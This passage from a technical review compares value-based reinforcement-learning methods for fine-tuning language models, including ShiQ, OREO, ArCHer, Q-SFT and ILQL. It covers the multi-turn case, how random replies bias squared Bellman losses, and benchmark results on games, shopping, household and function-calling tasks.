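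Neither study gives error bars for its main table. Averaging 16 or 32 answers per problem reduces the noise in measuring one trained model, but it does not measure how much scores vary between training runs. The benchmarks are not independent tests either, because a lucky training run can raise all the scores together. Differences of one or two points could therefore easily be due to chance.

In the CBPO experiments of Cheng, Lu and colleagues, TBRM also slightly outperformed DAPO, the refined version of GRPO. With one clear loss and two narrow wins, TBRM looks about as accurate as a well-tuned policy gradient. ReVal may be somewhat better, but the group that designed it reported that result, and its lead on the six mathematics sets is only 0.7 points with the 7B model.

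All the models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters. As of late 2026, the strongest models have largely solved benchmarks of this kind, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing training methods. The rankings may not hold for much larger models or longer responses. ReVal needed a smaller β for longer responses, and a model that reasons for 50,000 tokens would probably need new settings.

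## Multi-turn tasks: random replies, turn rewards and results

A customer-service model might ask for an order number, call a function to look up the order, and then answer the customer's question. Success depends on the whole conversation, so training has to credit an early question that helps several turns later. Values of unfinished text should suit this. But a conversation also contains text that the model did not write, and some of the mathematics for single responses no longer holds when that text is unpredictable.

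### Which tokens count as actions

Within a turn nothing changes, because each token the model chooses extends the prefix by that token. After the last token of a turn, the next prefix also contains the reply from the user or tool, which researchers call the observation:

$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t).$$

Both Wang and colleagues, who introduced OREO, and Hong and colleagues, who introduced Q-SFT, define the state this way.

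Only the tokens that the model generated are actions, so the loss has to mask (skip) all the others. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) trains models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, and describes masking as the main change that preference training needs. In principle, the probability of the interpreter's reply is the same under every policy and cancels from the KL penalty. But a language model assigns its own probabilities to the interpreter's output, and these shift during training. If an error message has 300 tokens and each has a log-ratio of 0.1, an unmasked loss would add a penalty of 30β for text the model didn't generate.

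Rewards may come at the end of the conversation or after each turn. In a guessing game, for example, the model might lose one point for each question that doesn't end the game. Each turn's reward is assigned to the turn's last token, and ShiQ's loss can use it there unchanged. Choosing the rewards is harder. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that open-ended environments have no single right-or-wrong check, so developers must design a reward to suit the feedback in each one.

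### The bias from random replies

If the reply is random, the action value of the last token in a turn is an average over replies:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[V(s')\big].$$

This is a plain average, unlike the soft average over the model's own tokens, because the model cannot steer towards the better reply.

Suppose a question leads to a prefix worth 0 or a prefix worth 2, with equal chance and no reward in between. The right action value is 1. Each stored conversation contains only one of the replies, so the error is either +1 or −1, and its square is 1 even though the value is exactly right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result, which in the notation used here is

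$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\big(Q - r - V(s')\big)^2\Big] = \big(Q - r - \mathbb{E}_o[V(s')]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_o\big(V(s')\big).$$

The variance would be harmless if it were constant, but $V(s')$ comes from the network under training, which can lower the loss by making the later values more alike. Suppose the two later prefixes lead straight to rewards of 0 and 2. With the correct values, the squared errors before and after the reply add up to 1 per conversation on average. Changing the later values to 0.5 and 1.5 leaves an error of 0.25 before the reply and 0.25 after it, so the wrong values halve the loss.

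Path consistency also fails. Under the optimal policy, the regularised return is now 2 on some paths and 0 on others, so no single value of the prompt satisfies the equation on every path. The equation holds only on average over replies.

This can distort the policy as well as the values. Suppose the model chooses between two answers after either reply, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. Both answers earn 2 after the lucky reply and 0 after the unlucky one, so the optimal policy keeps the even split. With β = 0.1 and a fixed dataset that contains all four paths equally often, ReVal's response-level loss, in reward units, is 1 for this policy. The loss falls to about 0.71 if the model gives one of the two answers only once in a million times after the unlucky reply, because that raises the answer's regularised return from 0 to 1.31, closer to that of the lucky paths.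 ShiQ's loss has a second error term after the reply, which reduces this distortion but does not remove it. The loss is still lowest when the model gives one of the answers only about once in 4,000 times after the unlucky reply.

*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* squares only the total error. This causes no such bias in arithmetic, where nobody replies, but in a conversation the squared total still includes the variance of the replies, and each additional random reply can increase it. Clavier and colleagues say their theory extends to random transitions but acknowledge that the resulting loss would be biased.

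The size of the bias depends on how much the possible replies differ in value. Random differences in wording alone, such as "yes" or "yep", cause no bias, but a user who may or may not lose patience causes a lot, as can an opponent in a game or a web page whose contents change. Hidden information has the same effect. In Twenty Questions, the secret word determines the other player's answers, but the model's input does not include the word, so the answers are random given that input.

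Calculators, code interpreters and simulated file systems usually return the same output for the same input, so they create little or no bias. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) assumes deterministic transitions for agents that use tools.

### Ways to remove the bias

The simplest remedy is to stop the gradient from changing the later values. If $V(s')$ comes from a target network, a delayed copy of the model, the variance is constant during each update and the best fit for $Q$ is the average over replies. ILQL uses a target network. Clavier and colleagues reject target networks because they consider the extra memory unnecessary. That is reasonable for single responses but less so for conversations with live users.

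OREO's stop-gradient provides similar protection. Its separate value network fits the average return, which is 1 in the example. The policy loss treats everything after the current token as a constant, so good or bad luck in the first reply cannot change the probabilities of tokens in the second turn. For tokens in the first turn, the lucky and unlucky errors cancel on average. A separate value network would not be enough without the stop-gradient. DRO also has a separate value network, but its single error per response produces a gradient for every token, including those after the reply.

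A third remedy takes two independent replies to the same turn and multiplies their errors instead of squaring one error. In the example, the product is +1 when the two replies lead to the same value and −1 when they differ, so it averages zero, as it should for a correct value. This requires a simulator that can replay the same turn. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* notes that offline data never provides the second reply. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) discusses an alternative that needs only one reply but turns training into a minimax problem, which is generally nonconvex for neural networks.

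Fresh data also removes the bias from response-level losses if the stored value of the prompt is correct. The gradient of the squared error is then an ordinary policy gradient, which stays correct when the environment is random. The problem is therefore worst for old or fixed data, where value-based methods are supposed to have an advantage.

### One value per token or one per turn

A conversation of ten turns with 64 tokens each has 640 token-level decisions but only ten turn-level ones. If values pass back one token at a time, as in ILQL, a reward at the end takes a long time to affect the values at the beginning. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) reports that ILQL took more than ten days to converge on one of its tasks, compared with less than a day for fine-tuning on the most successful conversations.

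Treating a whole turn as one action shortens the chain, but nobody can search over every possible message for the best one. ArCHer therefore splits the work. A critic learns one action value and one state value per turn, using the losses

$$\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[\big(V(s) - \bar Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $a$ is an entire message and the bars mark delayed copies. The first loss uses stored conversations from any stage of training. For the second, the current model writes new messages at stored prefixes and the critic rates them, which needs no reply from the environment. The model then learns token by token with an ordinary policy gradient, in which the advantage of the whole message takes the place of the reward. The delayed copies also prevent the bias from random replies.

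Zhou and colleagues prove that a token-level critic's worst-case error in estimating advantages is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times that of a turn-level critic, for turns of up to $L$ tokens. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 64 tokens, the factor is 7.6. Both critics need the same data coverage, because a conversation contains the same text whether it is divided into tokens or turns. The theorem compares critics that learn from their own estimate at the next step, so it has little bearing on ShiQ or OREO, which sum rewards to the end and do not have to pass them back one token at a time.

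The experiments used a small GPT-2 model as the policy and tested five tasks, with three runs each in the main comparisons. ArCHer did best on the four harder tasks: a city-guessing game, two versions of Twenty Questions, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. On the fifth, a detective game, it matched the best alternative. In WebShop it also beat the much larger GPT-3.5 with expert-written prompts.

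The most prominent result is ArCHer's data efficiency on Twenty Questions, where it reached an average score of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000. But −17 is a modest score, because the conversations in the benchmark's dataset already average −17.3. The comparison shows that PPO learned extremely slowly here. It doesn't show that ArCHer would keep its roughly hundredfold advantage up to a good score.

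ArCHer's usual way of training the policy failed on a fixed dataset. It scored −20 on Twenty Questions, the lowest possible score, presumably because the policy found messages that the critic overrated and there were no new conversations to correct the error. Training the policy to imitate stored messages, weighted by their advantage, raised the score to −14.1. Imitating all conversations without weighting scored −16.8, and imitating only the best ones scored −15.4.

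More recent papers mostly agree that turns matter but disagree about whether to drop token-level values. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats each turn as a single action and argues that token-level critics are poorly suited to the structure of multi-turn tasks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) applies ILQL's two losses to whole messages, computing both values from the network's hidden state at the last token.

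*VETTA* (2026) estimates values for both turns and tokens, using a separate output head for each. The turn's advantage sets the overall credit, and a centred correction adjusts it for individual tokens. VETTA had a higher overall success rate than methods with and without critics on all four benchmarks tested. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, it performed well with both frequent and sparse rewards. The critic can also be fairly small, since VETTA still performed well in two household and shopping environments when the critic kept only the early layers of the transformer.

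The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes SORL, a policy-gradient method that reuses older data. It computes one importance weight per turn and suppresses unreliable updates from that data. A turn's weight is less extreme than a whole conversation's, but it doesn't account for changes in the probability of earlier turns.

### Offline comparisons on games, shopping and household tasks

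The broadest comparison of methods is *LMRL Gym*, by Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023). Their benchmark has eight tasks, two of them in two versions. Each task comes with a dataset and a simulator that plays the other side. In the dialogue tasks, the simulator is another language model. They trained GPT-2 models and rescaled the scores so that 0 is the lowest possible return, 50 is the dataset average and 100 is the highest possible return.

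In the table, "MC returns" means Monte Carlo returns, a method that trains action values to predict the reward earned over the rest of the stored conversation, without using later value estimates. PPO could collect up to 100,000 new samples, while the four methods to its left used only the dataset.

| Task | Imitation | Imitation of best examples | MC returns | ILQL | PPO | GPT-4 with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
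| Maze, position given | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 | 78.2 |
| Maze, position hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 | 60.4 |
| Text navigation, location given | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 67.5 |
| Text navigation, location hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 | 40.2 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 | 15.4 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 | 0 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 | 0 |
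| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 95.7 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 | 92.3 |
| Car dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 53.5 |

ILQL scores far higher than MC returns in the mazes, where it can join the good half of one path to the good half of another. MC returns cannot do this, because its values measure how well whoever produced the data went on to do. But MC returns beats ILQL on all three dialogue tasks, by between 4 and 13 points. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that learning from later value estimates is harder to scale to complex language. The bias from random replies is an unlikely cause, since ILQL uses a target network. In full games of chess, no method reached even the dataset's average, so the small differences between methods there mean little.

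These scores come from simulators, so they are limited evidence about real users. GPT-4's high scores in Twenty Questions and Guess My City may partly reflect its similarity to GPT-3.5, which wrote the original conversations behind the simulators. Both value-based methods are still in use. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses MC returns and ILQL as its two offline methods.

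Q-SFT, which stores action values as token probabilities, was partly a response to ILQL's trouble with language. Hong and colleagues tested it on three of the benchmark's games, on WebShop, and on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the model must find and move objects. ReAct, one of the baselines, prompts a much larger model to reason before each step. The ALFWorld column below is the unweighted average of the success rates Hong and colleagues report for six types of task.

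| Method | Chess | Wordle | Twenty Questions | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0 | −4.96 | −13.2 | 20.7% | 0.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.11 | −3.81 | −17.3 | 13.7% | 0.55 |
| ILQL | 0.09 | −2.08 | −14.2 | 9.5% | – |
| Offline ArCHer | – | – | – | – | 0.57 |
| Q-SFT | 0.15 | −2.11 | −13.1 | 22.0% | 0.63 |

ILQL does worse than supervised fine-tuning on the household tasks, while Q-SFT does better than both. Much of Q-SFT's lead over fine-tuning comes from cleaning and cooling objects, where Q-SFT succeeded 19% and 18% of the time and fine-tuning never did. The two methods are practically equal on simply picking up an object, at 39% and 38%. Each figure comes from 100 evaluations, so a success rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

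Hong and colleagues attribute Q-SFT's success to keeping what the model learned in pre-training. The chess and Wordle results cannot test this, because those models started from random weights. A better test used larger versions of GPT-2 and only 10% of the Twenty Questions data. Q-SFT's lead over ILQL was significant with the larger models, as we would expect if their explanation is right. Dividing by small probabilities in Q-SFT's target evidently did not ruin training at this scale, although the largest model had only about five times as many parameters as the 345-million-parameter version.

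Wang and colleagues tested OREO on household tasks in ALFWorld, using 3,119 training examples with written reasoning at each step. They evaluated the models on 140 tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in unfamiliar ones, and report that OREO beat the offline baselines in both ALFWorld and mathematics. In mathematics they could use the value network to search several steps ahead. That is impossible in ALFWorld because the model doesn't know what it will see after an action, so they generated several possible actions at each step and chose the one with the highest value.

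### Preferences between whole conversations

Multi-turn DPO sums the log-ratios of the model's own tokens over the whole conversation. Rafailov and colleagues derive its loss from the token-level Bellman equation, and the value of the prompt cancels, as it does for single responses.

Xiong and colleagues applied this idea to mathematics with a code interpreter, collecting new solutions from the current model in each round and preferring those with a correct final answer. Gemma-1.1-7B improved by 6.4 percentage points to 83.9% on GSM8K and by 5.1 points to 51.2% on MATH. The newer Gemma-2-9B gained less, improving by 2.2 points to 86.3% on GSM8K and by 3.5 points to 54.5% on MATH. These gains are over supervised fine-tuning, so they measure the effect of preference training as a whole and don't isolate the benefit of masking.

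The derivation requires deterministic replies. An interpreter's replies are close enough, but a live user's replies vary, so one conversation may win only because the user happened to give a more helpful reply. Suppose the model asks the same question in two conversations and gets a helpful reply in only one. The log-ratios of the shared question cancel, so the loss attributes the whole difference in outcome to what the model said after the reply. Training then makes the continuation after the helpful reply more likely and the one after the unhelpful reply less likely, even if both were the best possible.

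Shani and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2024. As Clavier and colleagues describe it, the model plays against itself to find a strategy that holds up against every alternative, which suits cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method needs comparisons between full conversations, and its implementation includes a learned critic.

SWEET-RL, from Meta, uses a critic that *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes as privileged, meaning that it receives information during training that the policy lacks. In Twenty Questions, such a critic could be given the secret word, which would make the replies predictable. ShiQ's single network could not use the secret word.

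### ShiQ on function calls

ShiQ's only multi-turn test with a language model used BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model has to call functions in the right order over several turns. The benchmark scores the resulting state of the system rather than the text of the calls. Clavier and colleagues trained Cohere's R7B model for one pass through 160 of the 200 samples and held out the other 40 for testing. They tried three values of β and kept the best.

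Multi-turn versions of DPO and CoPG increased the total reward per conversation, but ShiQ increased it more. Clavier and colleagues attribute this to ShiQ's use of where each reward occurs in the conversation. CoPG uses only the total reward, and DPO uses only which of two totals is higher.

In the ablation, ShiQ/tk was a turn-level loss with one squared error at the start of each turn, and it also used the turn rewards. It did as well as the full version, so having an error at every token does not explain why ShiQ won. Clavier and colleagues say there is no reason to expect a difference when rewards come once per turn. ShiQ/init, which leaves out the reference model's log-partition, did worse than both, as it had in single-turn dialogue. The researchers did not test ShiQ/ms, the one-step version, because of the resources it would have required.

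It is less certain that the gain came from knowing the rewards' positions. With deterministic tools, as in single-turn text, the total rewards alone determine the optimal policy. Knowing the positions can help only in reaching that policy during training, and early in training ShiQ does not use them very well. Suppose a conversation has three turns with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Before the model has learned any values, the errors at the start of the turns are 2, 1 and 0. Each token is weighted by the sum of the errors up to its turn, so tokens in the three turns get weights of 2, 3 and 3, and the failed turn is reinforced as strongly as the successful one before it. With OREO's stop-gradient, the weights would be 2, 1 and 0. ShiQ has to learn the values before it can correct this.

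The test set is also very small. If each conversation either passed or failed, a success rate of 50% on 40 conversations would have a standard error of 8 points. Choosing β by performance on the same conversations would make the best runs look somewhat better than they are. The experiment used a version of the benchmark from before a 2025 revision, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on later versions. Because the functions are programs, the experiment doesn't test how ShiQ handles random replies.

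A cleaner test would train ShiQ twice on the same conversations, once with rewards at each turn and once with their total moved to the end. If the second run did as well, the advantage over CoPG would have to come from something other than the per-turn rewards, such as the stored values or the choice of β.
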